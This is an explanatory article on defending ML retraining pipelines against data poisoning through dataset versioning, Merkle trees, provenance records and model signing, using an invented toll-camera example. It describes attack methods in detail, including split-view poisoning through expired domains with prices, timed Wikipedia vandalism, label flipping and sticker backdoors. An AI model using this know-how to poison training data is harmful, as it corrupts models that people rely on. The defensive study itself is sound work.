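# Data Provenance, Lineage and Signed Artifacts as Controls Against Poisoning in Retraining Pipelines

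## Retraining on field data, poisoning, and what an assurance argument must show

Machine-learning models tend to lose accuracy as the world changes, so many operators train new versions on field data, meaning the sensor recordings, messages, ratings and corrections that come from a deployed system or its users. A contributor is any device, account, person or vendor whose data or labels enter the training set. Someone who can influence that data can influence the next model. Poisoning means influencing training data, code or weights (the numbers a model learns) so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants.

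An operator can address part of this threat by freezing each version of a dataset, signing datasets and models cryptographically, keeping signed records of each training run, and listing the datasets behind a model in a machine-readable inventory. Several of these controls come from software engineering, where they protect programs on their way from developer to user. Retraining adds a difficulty because much of the data comes repeatedly from outside parties whom the operator does not supervise.

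The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks outside the laboratory are harder because the attacker needs some control over training, but NIST lists three. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter in their favour. Someone also submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, to make it misclassify that family. All three attacks began after the first release and relied on the operator continuing to update the model.

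### One retraining cycle

In an invented example, a road authority runs 2,000 roadside cameras, and a model on each camera sorts passing vehicles into cars, buses and lorries so that the authority can charge lorries a toll. Each camera sends 50 labelled images a month, and the resulting 100,000 images feed a monthly retraining. One camera supplies 0.05 per cent of the month's images, so 20 cameras supply 1 per cent.

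The month begins with collection, when each camera saves 50 images and its onboard model gives each one a provisional label, such as "lorry". The camera then transmits the images and labels over a mobile network to the authority's server. Labelling staff at an outside firm confirm or correct each provisional label. The images and final labels then go into storage, where they may stay for weeks. The authority also stores a public image collection from the web there, because its cameras capture few rare vehicles. Preprocessing scripts then crop and resize the images, remove duplicates and write out the training set.

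Training runs on rented machines in a data centre. It starts from last month's model and adjusts the weights until the model's predictions fit the new labels. The authority then tests the new model on images that it kept out of training. If the accuracy is good enough, the authority sends the model to all 2,000 cameras, which begin collecting images for the next month.

Every step leaves behind stored objects, called artifacts, including image files, a label file, scripts, checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and the released model.

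Each model helps train the next, so a poisoned model from March supplies both the provisional labels and the starting weights for April. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the NSA, CISA, FBI and allied security agencies, therefore recommends that operators repeat verification and validation whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, and hold that data to the same security standards as the original training data.

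### What attackers want from a poisoned model

General degradation, which NIST calls availability poisoning because users lose a service they can rely on, makes the model worse on everything. A vandal could cause it by swapping the labels "lorry" and "car" on enough of the authority's training images. The damage usually shows in ordinary accuracy figures, and crude label swapping may require altering a large share of the training set.

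A targeted error changes the model's answer for a few chosen inputs and leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged. For example, a haulier might want the model to classify one particular lorry as a car. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier for dogs and parrots. After the attack, the classifier still gets almost every picture right, but its decision boundary has shifted just enough that it classifies one specific dog as a parrot. NIST describes this kind of poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against.

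A backdoor is poisoned behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. In an early demonstration that Cinà and colleagues recount, a yellow sticker on a stop sign made a traffic-sign classifier report a speed limit. On the toll road, any driver who knew about a similar backdoor could put a yellow sticker on a lorry's tailgate and have it classified as a car. The authority's test images contain no such stickers, so testing before release would not reveal the backdoor. Inspecting the data may not reveal it either. NIST cites a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features unless the defender assumes something about the attack.

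In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example is correctly labelled, and the harm comes from which examples the attacker chose or how they altered the images. These attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks that use wrong labels, but NIST considers them more realistic because many attackers can submit data and cannot control how it is labelled.

### Eight routes into the model

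An attacker can pursue the same aim from several places. NIST sorts attacks by what the attacker controls, such as training data, labels, source code or the model itself. The camera system has eight points of entry, and an operator needs to know them to decide where to put checks.

1. Poisoned input from a genuine contributor. A real camera with valid credentials sends harmful images through the normal channel. Its owner may have tampered with it, or somebody may have parked stickered cars in front of it. Users who rate a chatbot's answers can do the same with false praise, as Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out.

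2. Forged or replayed input. An outsider who has no camera sends images under the name of camera 812. Alternatively, the outsider records one of that camera's genuine transmissions and sends it again, so that one foggy night counts forty times over.

3. External data changed before download. Public image collections often consist of a list of web addresses, and the pictures behind the addresses can change after the curator has drawn up the list. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, an attacker can buy expired domains on such a list, and roughly $1,000 often buys enough of a dataset for effective poisoning. For one collection, COYO-700M, $60 could be enough. Wikipedia is open to a variant, because it publishes snapshots at known times and an attacker can edit pages shortly before. One analysis put the share of Wikipedia that attackers could poison in this way at up to 6.5 per cent.

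4. Dishonest labels. Someone at the labelling firm marks lorries as cars. Control over labels makes a targeted error easy: the attacker inserts several examples with the wrong label, and the model learns it.

5. Edits to stored data. An employee, or an intruder on the server, changes images or labels that are already in storage. Banerjee and Aarne worry about this route for the private datasets that companies use in the late stages of training a language model. An insider can study the company's filters and write poison that passes them, and the company may vet such data less strictly than text from the web.

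6. Compromised code or dependency. The attacker alters a preprocessing script, the training program or one of the open-source libraries that it loads. The data can stay clean throughout. NIST cites an attack on dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training. Whoever manipulates the random choices can lower the model's accuracy on selected classes.

7. Compromised training platform. The rented machines, or the people who run them, do something other than the job that the authority ordered. Cinà and colleagues describe how a dishonest training service, or someone who intercepts the traffic, can return a manipulated model whose accuracy is still high enough to pass the customer's acceptance test.

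8. A swapped model, or a poisoned model used as starting point or labeller. Someone trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the genuine file. Or the authority brings the poison in itself, by building on another party's poisoned model or by letting one label its images. Cleaning up afterwards is uncertain, since some backdoors survive when the new owner retrains the model's last layers on clean data.

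A genuine contributor can greatly influence a model with a small share of the data. *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, 2020) simulates an attack on a detector of suspicious program launches that 247 computers trained together. Each computer recorded for 24 hours which programs started which others, and how often. A server merged these records into a common model and sent it back to the computers. The attacker controlled one computer and aimed to make one rare, alarming pair of programs look more ordinary.

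Adding 9,047 invented launches to that computer's table moved the pair from anomaly category 50 to category 30, on a scale where higher numbers are more suspicious. The average computer reported about 91,000 launches, so the addition did not stand out. A larger shift, from category 40 to category 10, took 345,466 invented launches, which the researchers thought should raise an alarm.

The result casts some doubt on a rule of thumb in guidance from NSA, CISA and FBI, which advises operators to treat slow, gradual change as probable drift (field data naturally moving away from the old training data) and abrupt change as a probable attack. Operators following this rule would flag the larger of the two attacks but might well mistake the smaller one for drift, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that ordinary drift could easily cause changes of the same kind.

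### Integrity, authenticity, provenance and lineage

Integrity means that an artifact has not changed since a stated moment. NIST's online glossary defines *data integrity* as the absence of unauthorised alteration since the data was created, transmitted or stored. Its entry for *integrity authentication* uses the moment when someone created a signature or authentication code for the data. The choice of moment matters because the seal cannot reveal a change made inside the camera if the authority only seals its images an hour later, when they arrive at the server.

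Writers on AI security also use "integrity" more broadly. Banerjee and Aarne use it to mean that an AI system is free from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its behaviour, and NIST's taxonomy classifies backdoors under "integrity violation". In this broad sense, a backdoored model lacks integrity even if every file in its training set is unchanged. A file check can test integrity only in the narrow sense, which is the sense that matters for the controls on datasets and models.

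Authenticity means that an artifact comes from its claimed source, and NIST's *authenticity* entry has the same core meaning. Authenticity depends on integrity, because nobody can verify the origin of data that has changed in transit (Shirey, 2007, *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*).

Provenance is the record of where an artifact came from and how it was produced. NIST's *provenance* entry describes a chronology of origin, development, ownership, location and changes. Lineage is the chain of provenance records that links a model back through every dataset, transformation and earlier model. Usage of the two terms varies. *Data Provenance*, from the US medical-library network NNLM, gives "data lineage" as another name for provenance, while Shared Assessments' *Data Lineage and Data Provenance* (2020) uses it for tracking data from its origin through each processing step. The distinction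 matters in retraining because April's images can have excellent provenance while the lineage of April's model also includes March's model, February's model and everything used to build them.

These four properties do not guarantee that the data is true (an image and its label match the world) or harmless (training on it does not serve an attacker). The distinction between such properties and truth is an old one in computer security. Shirey separates data integrity, the constancy of data values, from the accuracy of the information behind the values and the trustworthiness of their source. Similarly, the agencies' guidance cautions that content credentials, which are a form of signed provenance metadata for media files, do not by themselves show whether a picture is true.

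The following cases each have one property and lack another that people often take for granted along with it.

| Present | Missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Authenticity | An impostor's images arrive under the name of camera 812, and nobody touches them afterwards. |
| Integrity | Truth | A labeller types "car" under a picture of a lorry, and the label file stays unchanged for a year. |
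| Authenticity | Truth | Camera 812 did send the image, but mud on the lens made its model mistake a bus for a lorry. |
| Provenance | Authenticity | A spreadsheet gives camera 812 as the source, but a clerk filled in that column from memory. |
| Provenance | Lineage | The records for April's images are complete, but nobody kept any for the March model that labelled them. |
| Provenance | Truth | A photograph carries its full editing history, and the scene in it was a piece of theatre. |
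| Truth | Harmlessness | Every image shows a real car with the correct label, and every car wears the yellow sticker that the attacker wants the model to associate with cars. |

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function reads a whole file and computes a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing one pixel in a camera image produces a different one. With a sound cryptographic hash function, nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Simpler checksums lack this property. The cyclic redundancy check, for example, is designed to detect accidental changes, and a deliberate attacker can alter a file without changing its checksum.

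A hash alone does not show who produced it, so anyone who can replace both an image and its stored hash can make the two match again. A digital signature ties the hash to the holder of a key. The signer has a private key, which nobody else should hold, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. In Shirey's account, the signer hashes the file and transforms the hash with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient hashes the file again and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches the new hash.

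Suppose each camera signs its images. A valid signature then shows the authority that someone with camera 812's private key signed exactly these bytes. It does not prove that camera 812 took the picture, because a thief with a copy of the key can produce equally valid signatures. A signature also does not stop anyone from altering a file. As Shirey notes, integrity services detect and report changes but cannot in general prevent them. A person or program still has to check the signature and reject any file that fails.

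### The assurance case

Safety engineers in fields such as rail and nuclear power use assurance cases to explain why they trust a system. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property, called the claim, in a stated setting. Suppose the road authority claims that nobody altered the month's 100,000 images between their arrival on the server and the start of training. Its evidence is a signed list of hashes, each recorded the day its image arrived, and a log showing that all 100,000 files still matched those hashes just before preprocessing. The argument is the reasoning that links this evidence to the claim: a matching hash means an unchanged file, so 100,000 matches mean that no image was altered.

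The reasoning also needs an assumption, which must be true but is not shown by the evidence. One assumption here is that no attacker holds the key that signed the list. A defeater is a specific reason why the claim might be false despite its evidence. An obvious one here is that somebody could have edited the files during the six hours of preprocessing after the check. The authority can respond with more evidence, such as a second check at the start of training, or shorten the period that the claim covers.

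Retraining makes such a case harder to maintain. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of machine learning in production. They point out that traditional safety standards rely largely on deterministic behaviour, static code reviews and test coverage fixed in advance, whereas a learned model depends heavily on its data and can degrade after deployment. Trust in the model therefore needs evidence throughout its life, which for the cameras means fresh evidence every month. The review describes pipelines that automatically block updates that lack verifiable provenance. They also found many proposals and prototypes but fewer evaluations in realistic production settings.

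An operator with signed data and complete records still cannot claim that the model is free of poisoning. NIST recommends provenance and integrity attestation (signed statements about an artifact) among measures that mitigate some of the risk of targeted poisoning. For poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance, it places them after data cleaning, to protect a dataset from which the operator has already tried to remove the poison.

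The question is which of the eight routes an assurance argument can call closed because of these controls. A route is closed if, under assumptions stated in the argument, an attacker who uses it cannot get poison into the released model without first failing a check. A control that only makes an attack harder, or helps the operator find the source afterwards, may be well worth having, but an argument that relies on it has to make a weaker claim.

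## Versioning and hashing datasets

The road authority must identify exactly which images were in April's training set before it can claim that nobody altered them. A folder named "april" does not identify them, because staff can add, delete and overwrite files without changing its name. Operators therefore hash every file and keep the hashes in a list called a manifest.

### Content addressing and snapshots

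Some storage tools also use the hash as the file's address, a method called content addressing. One example is DVC, an open-source tool for versioning data alongside code. According to DVC's *Internal Directories and Files*, the tool computes a 32-character hash of a file's contents, then names a folder after the first two characters and the stored file after the rest. Identical images from two cameras therefore have the same address, and the store keeps one copy. If somebody crops an image, the new version gets its own address and the original stays where it was.

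For a folder of images, DVC writes a listing that pairs each file name with a hash, and then hashes the listing, so a single hash identifies all 100,000 images. DVC records that hash in a small pointer file, which the authority can keep in Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to code. To rebuild March's training set, an engineer retrieves March's pointer file, and DVC uses the hashes to fetch exactly the files the authority used.

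DVC's sister project lakeFS suits larger collections. Its basic unit is the commit, an immutable snapshot of everything in a repository, and lakeFS guarantees that anyone who opens a commit sees the data exactly as it was when the commit was made. The files remain in an ordinary cloud store, and lakeFS manages pointers to them. An intruder with write access to that store could presumably bypass lakeFS and overwrite a file directly, so the guarantee holds only if the authority also locks the store.

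Some of DVC's design choices protect better against accidental changes than against attacks. Its pointer files support only MD5. Debian's *cache.md*, a design note on caching in a build tool, says that people can deliberately create two different files with the same hash, especially with a weak hash function like MD5. An attacker cannot practically create a file that matches the hash of an image someone else has already taken, but a contributor who prepares both files in advance could submit the harmless one for inspection and later swap in the other without changing the hash. For files in some external locations, DVC records an identifier that the storage server supplies, so the check is only as trustworthy as the server. DVC also stores hashes with timestamps to avoid recomputing them, so an intruder who edits a file and resets its timestamp might escape a routine check.

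DVC can miss even accidental damage. In *How to identify data corruption?*, a post on DVC's user forum, tfriedel described downloading a file that was too short and did not match its recorded hash, with no warning from DVC. A setting mentioned in a reply makes DVC compare hashes on every download. An operator who wants protection against tampering should turn it on and keep a second manifest that uses a stronger hash function, such as SHA-256.

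### The Merkle tree

Checking one image against a plain manifest requires the whole list, because the manifest's single hash covers every line. A Merkle tree arranges the hashes so that a much shorter proof is enough.

For each image, the authority joins the image's number, its label and the hash of its file, and hashes the result. These 100,000 hashes are the leaves of the tree. The authority then hashes neighbouring leaves together in pairs, which gives 50,000 hashes, pairs those to get 25,000, and continues upwards. When a level has an odd number of hashes, the last one moves up unpaired. After 17 rounds a single hash remains, the root. (Sixteen rounds could handle only 65,536 leaves, and 17 can handle 131,072.)

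Suppose the labelling firm wants to confirm that the training set contains image 41,207 with the label "lorry". The authority sends the neighbouring leaf, then the neighbouring hash one level up, and so on to the top, for at most 17 hashes, or 544 bytes with SHA-256. The firm computes the leaf from its own copy of the image and label, combines it with these hashes in order and compares the result with the root. If the two match, the set contains that image with that label.

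Now an intruder changes the label to "car". The leaf changes, and so do all 17 hashes on the path above it, including the root. The other 99,999 leaves stay the same. An investigator who has both trees can start at the root, follow the branch that differs at each level and reach the relabeled image in 17 steps. lakeFS's *versioning internals* describes a two-layer tree designed with the same aim. If one object in a billion changes, the work of saving or comparing versions should be proportional to that one change.

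A membership proof shows nothing about the rest of the set, so the firm can confirm its own label without knowing that somebody has added 500 poisoned images. To rule out additions, the authority has to recompute the root from every file the training program is about to read, and a plain manifest works just as well for this. In either case, the authority has to protect the stored hash from replacement, by signing it or publishing it where nobody can rewrite it.

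### Split-view poisoning

Route 3, external data changed before download, exists because curators of large image collections often publish only web addresses and captions, to save storage and avoid copyright and privacy problems. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls an attack through expired domains on such a list split-view poisoning, because the curator saw one picture at an address and later users receive another. The attacker cannot change the captions, which are in the published list.

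The researchers priced the attack for ten collections. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to buy the domains hosting at least 0.01 per cent of the images in each, which for LAION-400M means about 40,000 images. For $1,000, the share ranged from about 0.01 to 0.61 per cent. (The paper's text gives a slightly higher range, probably from a survey in 2022.) Older collections were generally more exposed, but new ones were also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought the domains hosting 0.1 per cent of its images, because the curators had spent nearly a year gathering addresses and some domains had already lapsed.

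Much smaller shares can be enough. Carlini and colleagues altered their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it to match images with captions. For a target word such as "apple", they chose 1,000 captions that contained the word and whose pictures were hosted on cheap expired domains, then replaced all those pictures with a single unrelated one. This altered 0.00025 per cent of the dataset. For six of the ten target words, the trained model classified the unrelated picture as the target. A second attack, using the same number of pictures per target, made a safety filter flag harmless images as indecent in 90 per cent of cases.

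The team bought several expired domains and logged the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded these collections. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the collections for signs of a real attack and found none.

The defence against split-view poisoning is to publish a SHA-256 hash of every picture along with its address, so that the downloading program can discard any picture that does not match. This stops the attack completely for pictures that the curator hashed before the attacker took over the domain hosting them. One reviewer of the paper on this attack objected that it exposes no new weakness, since it works only where standard integrity protection is absent. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked this protection.

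Publishers have since added image hashes to six of the ten collections, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, according to the 2024 conference version of the paper. An overview table in the same version still marks all six as lacking hashes, probably because it shows their status before the warning. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But three new collections released after the paper first appeared came without hashes.

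Publishing hashes also gives no protection if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, included hashes before the study. Among the six most popular download scripts for each, the researchers found only one that checked the hashes.

### Why hashing rejects harmless changes

Publishers and users have a legitimate reason to hesitate to rely on hashes, because any change to a file changes its hash. If a website compresses an image further or replaces it with a sharper version, the hash changes just as it would after an attack. Carlini and colleagues had kept the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018 and downloaded the collection again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who rejected every image that didn't match would have lost two thirds of the collection, presumably nearly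 all of it to ordinary website maintenance.

A perceptual hash summarises what a picture looks like, so a resized copy gets the same or nearly the same value. But an attacker can craft a poisoned picture to match the original's perceptual hash. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, but Carlini and colleagues do not count them as protection.

The road authority can avoid most of this cost by downloading a public collection once, keeping its own copy and hashing that, instead of fetching the same data from third parties every month. Its scripts should leave the original image unchanged when they crop or resize it. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend storing every lasting alteration as a new entry with a record of what changed, so that each version has its own hash.

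### Frontrunning poisoning

Carlini and colleagues call the attack on Wikipedia's snapshots frontrunning, because the attacker makes a harmful edit just before the snapshot, too late for volunteers to undo it first. The English snapshot starts on the 1st and 20th of each month, copies articles in order of ID number and takes nearly a day. The researchers could predict from earlier runs when a given article would be copied, usually to within half an hour.

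Volunteers often take longer than that to undo a bad edit. About 32 per cent of the corrections the researchers examined came after more than an hour. The 6.5 per cent mentioned earlier combines both measurements for English articles. For 35 other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2. The researchers worked only from edit histories and made no edits themselves. They expect account bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these percentages.

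Hashing does not protect users from vandalism captured in a copy of Wikipedia. If Wikipedia hashes the finished copy, users can confirm that they received it intact, but it still contains the vandalised articles. If a volunteer corrects an article ten minutes later, the correction changes only the live page.

Allowing time for review before a snapshot becomes final helps keep out bad edits. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold each copy for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors make in that time. Carlini and colleagues estimate that lengthening the review from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent. Attackers could still choose neglected articles or make edits that look valid to human readers, a limit that the NSA, CISA and FBI also acknowledge.

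Data crawled from the open web is even harder to verify because there is no trusted original to hash. The agencies suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would need to control many of them.

### Forty-eight flipped labels

Labels are far smaller than images, and changing one takes a few keystrokes. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) measured the effect of such changes on a system much like the toll cameras, a small neural network that recognises vehicles by sound. The data were about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, of which 84.4 per cent were of cars and 2.7 per cent of trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars and left the recordings untouched. Over three training runs with different random seeds, the network classed 95.7 per cent of the test trucks as cars, compared with almost none before.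 Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent.

Dahme also tried to plant a backdoor by adding a small bright square to the image of the sound that the network reads. The network misclassified 94.87 per cent of trucks both with and without the square, so the flipped labels alone had caused the errors.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect poisoning because it weights each class's accuracy by how common the class is in the test set, so an attack on a rare class can lower it only slightly. If an attack spoils only the answers for trucks, and trucks make up 2.7 per cent of the test set, accuracy can fall by at most 2.7 percentage points, and by less if the clean network already got some trucks wrong.

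Dahme goes too far in concluding that such attacks are provably invisible to anyone who monitors overall accuracy, whatever the method of attack. The limit fails if the attack also damages other classes, and a small drop may still be detectable. Whether an operator would notice a drop of 2.7 points depends on how much accuracy normally varies between training runs, and three runs per setting give only a rough estimate of that. Operators should still check the accuracy for each class separately, as Dahme also recommends. This helps only if the test labels are correct, and a firm that labels both the training and test sets could flip labels in both.

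The experiment has other weaknesses. It tested only one small network. Dahme, the sole author, is chief technology officer and a partner at the investment firm Hack VC. The paper describes the 48 labels as 0.5 per cent of the data, but they are about 26 per cent of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of about 39 trucks, so one truck changes the result by more than two percentage points. One row of results lists 192 flipped truck labels, more than the number of trucks in the training set.

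The accuracy figures are odd as well. A network that always answered "car" would score 84.4 per cent, so the clean network's 87.6 per cent is a weak baseline. If the clean network had recognised most trucks, losing nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but accuracy did not change. Either it had recognised few trucks to begin with, or gains elsewhere cancelled the loss. The experiment makes it plausible that a few dozen wrong labels can ruin a network's recognition of a rare class, but I would put little weight on its exact percentages.

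As a defence, Dahme proposes a Merkle tree whose leaves include the labels. A program computes and signs the root once the data are ready, and the training program recomputes it and stops if the two roots differ. This detects edits an intruder makes to the label file after signing, since changing even one label changes the root. But Dahme also lists a compromised labelling vendor as a possible attacker, and that vendor delivers wrong labels before anyone builds the tree. The root is then computed from the wrong labels, so every later check passes. Having the vendor compute the hash would not help, because a dishonest vendor can simply hash the wrong labels.

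In the toll system, each camera assigns a provisional label before the labelling firm sees the image. If the authority hashes these labels on arrival, it has a fixed record to compare with the firm's labels, and can count how often the firm changed "lorry" to "car". The comparison shows which images to look at again, but not which label is right.

### Inputs that nobody declared

A hash protects only the files included in it. The authority's training set depends on its preprocessing code as well as its images, and a change to the code can alter every image. In a DVC pipeline, an engineer declares which files each step reads. DVC reruns a step only if its definition or a declared input has changed; otherwise it reuses the old result.

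*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) tested how complete such declarations are in 714 public DVC pipelines. The study traced which local code files each step imports and compared them with the declared inputs. Of 3,969 steps that run Python code, 54 per cent had at least one undeclared code file, and 66 per cent of the pipelines contained such a step. Six per cent of the steps did not even declare the script they run.

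Most of these gaps are usually harmless, because the undeclared file seldom changes on its own. To see how often they matter, the researchers replayed 38,083 saved changes from the pipelines' histories. In 3.3 per cent of them, DVC's rule would have reused an old result although the code or settings behind it had changed. This happened at least once in 31 per cent of the pipelines. The researchers examined 40 such cases by hand. They confirmed an undeclared input in 36 and judged that the change had plausibly altered the result in 14.

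In one case, the office that assesses property values in Cook County, Illinois, did not declare the scripts that its pipeline's steps run. In January 2024 a programmer corrected one line in the script that measures how evenly the model values homes. DVC would have kept the old measurements because that script was not declared. In the replay, outdated results were reused in 83 of the 264 changes before August 2024, when the office declared the scripts, and in none of the 141 changes after that.

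Many public pipelines are course or personal projects, so companies may do better or worse. The method also misses some inputs, such as files whose names a program computes as it runs, so in that respect 3.3 per cent is a lower bound. Developers left these files undeclared by accident, but an attacker could exploit the same gap. Altering an undeclared helper file that crops the toll images would leave every recorded hash intact. When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla added the imported files to the declarations automatically, outdated reuse fell from 3.3 to 0.4 per cent of changes, while the share of steps that had to run rose only from 16.6 to 18.4 per cent.

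### When to take the hash

To detect edits to stored data (route 5), the authority should hash each image as it arrives and each label file as the firm delivers it. It should make the final check when the training program reads the files. NSA, CISA and FBI advise operators to abort the training run and audit the whole database if this check fails. With these measures, the authority can claim in its assurance argument that route 5 is closed between the initial hashing and the final check. The claim holds only if the hash function is sound, the intruder cannot replace the recorded hashes and the manifest covers every file the training program uses. Cropped and resized images need their own hashes from the moment the scripts create them, and the authority has to address those scripts separately in the argument.

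For external data (route 3), hashing protects against an attacker who changes a picture after the curator has hashed it, provided that the authority discards every file that doesn't match its hash. It can't detect edits made to a page before the snapshot. If a publisher offers no hashes, the authority can hash its own first download and reuse that copy every month. This avoids a new risk of poisoning at each retraining, but any poison in the first download stays in the training set.

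Dishonest labels (route 4) remain a threat no matter when the authority takes the hash, because the labeller chooses the wrong label before there is a file to protect. Hashing the labels on delivery still preserves the evidence. If lorries start passing as cars in June, the authority can examine exactly the labels it received in April.

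## Signing datasets and models

An intruder who can rewrite the stored hashes can hide an edit, so the road authority needs to sign its manifest with a key it keeps off the server. Signing the finished model the same way protects it in transit to the cameras.

### Signing a model folder

A model is usually a folder of several files. The authority's April model might consist of the weights, a configuration file and a list of class names. Somebody who swapped "car" and "lorry" in that list would make the model label lorries as cars without changing the weights, so the signature has to cover every file in the folder.

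OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry-backed body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) documents the program that implements it. The procedure has five steps.

1. The program hashes every file in the folder. It can split large files into pieces and hash those separately.
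2. It writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its hash.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. It stores the manifest, the signature and information for checking them in one file, called a bundle. The bundle sits beside the model, whose own files stay unchanged.
5. The recipient runs the program on the folder and tells it which signer to expect. The program checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the result with the manifest.

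The program has default settings for hashing and signing but none for verification. An attacker can replace the April model, sign the replacement with a new key and put a new bundle beside it. That signature is mathematically valid, so the recipient can detect the forgery only because they expected a different signer.

### Long-lived keys and ten-minute certificates

The authority could create one key pair, install the public key in every camera and sign each month's model with the private key. This needs no outside service, but the authority must guard the private key for years, and anyone who copies it can sign poisoned models unnoticed. A hardware security device makes copying harder because it signs internally without exporting the key. The OMS program supports such devices.

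Sigstore, the open-source project behind the program, also offers a way to sign without long-lived keys. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The signer's computer creates a new key pair. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate, typically valid for only ten minutes, that links the public key to that account. The computer signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to a transparency log, which is a public, append-only record. The log returns a proof that the entry is in its Merkle tree, which goes into the bundle. The signer no longer needs the private key, and recipients can check the signature long after the certificate has expired.

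An automated pipeline can have its own identity. On GitHub, for example, the certificate names the workflow file that requested it. The authority could configure its cameras to accept only models signed by its training workflow, so they would reject a model signed with an employee's personal account.

The log helps to expose misuse but does not prevent it. If a thief signs a model in the authority's name, the authority can find the entry, but only if somebody is watching the log. The proof in the bundle shows that an entry is in the log, but not that it is the only entry for the April model. Someone who controls the authority's account could log two April models and send one of them to a few chosen cameras. Both would pass verification until somebody compared the entries. Google therefore overstated the protection when it announced version 1.0 of the program in April 2025 and said that split-view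 attacks become impossible and every user gets exactly the same model.

### Whose signature counts

A successful signature check shows that the files have not changed since the holder of a particular identity signed them. Recipients must decide for themselves whether to trust that identity. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), puts this decision before the signature check. Names can mislead, and Meiklejohn and colleagues cite attackers on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, who made their uploads look like the work of reputable organisations. Such a model could carry a valid signature from the attacker's account.

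If an intruder alters the weights before the authority signs them, the signature protects the altered version. CoSAI therefore advises producers to sign as early as possible and recipients to verify just before loading the model into memory. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* places the signing step just before publication, so the signature cannot reveal tampering between training and signing. Google acknowledges that its guarantee assumes nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

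### From VAMP to OMS

Signatures were proposed as a defense against poisoning before OMS existed. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) adapts a Microsoft system for authenticating photographs and video. In the adapted system, VAMP, the makers of the dataset, the training software and the model each sign a manifest. The operator checks the data and software before training, and the new model's manifest points to the manifests of everything that went into it.

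VAMP's protection is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The threat model assumes that all of VAMP's own computers and software are secure, and the conclusion mentions mitigating only "one class of data poisoning attacks". The paper describes an implementation but does not report testing it against an attack.

The *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* from C2PA, the standards body behind content credentials, cites VAMP and extends the credentials from media files to datasets and models. Each credential lists the artifact's ingredients, so the credential for April's model would name March's model and April's images. The guidance also recommends credentials for the training, test and evaluation portions of a dataset, because an attacker can poison a model by changing how the data is divided or ordered.

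OMS is simpler and ties a set of files to a signer. Details such as training data sources were planned as later additions. CoSAI sets out three levels of maturity. The first is this basic protection of a single model. The second uses signatures to link a model to the models and data it depends on. The third adds signed statements about how the model was made, which software can check against an organisation's rules.

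### Adoption on model hubs

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also says that Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has integrated OMS, but then describes this work as an experiment with a prototype. The prototype automatically signs each upload under the uploader's Kaggle account.

Hugging Face is much larger, with more than two million models according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). It has long let publishers sign their changes with their own keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 that found such signatures on fewer than 2 per cent of models. I know of no newer figure for the whole site. Some publishers there have adopted signing on their own. For example, Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all of the company's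 Command models.

Dataset signing is less developed than model signing. The authority could sign a folder of images with the OMS program today, and Maruseac and colleagues include datasets among the files that a manifest can cover. But Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0, treats datasets as a future extension, and the announcements from NVIDIA, Kaggle and Cohere are about models. Linking a signed dataset to the model trained on it is harder than signing the dataset. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current approaches lack an efficient cryptographic way to do this.

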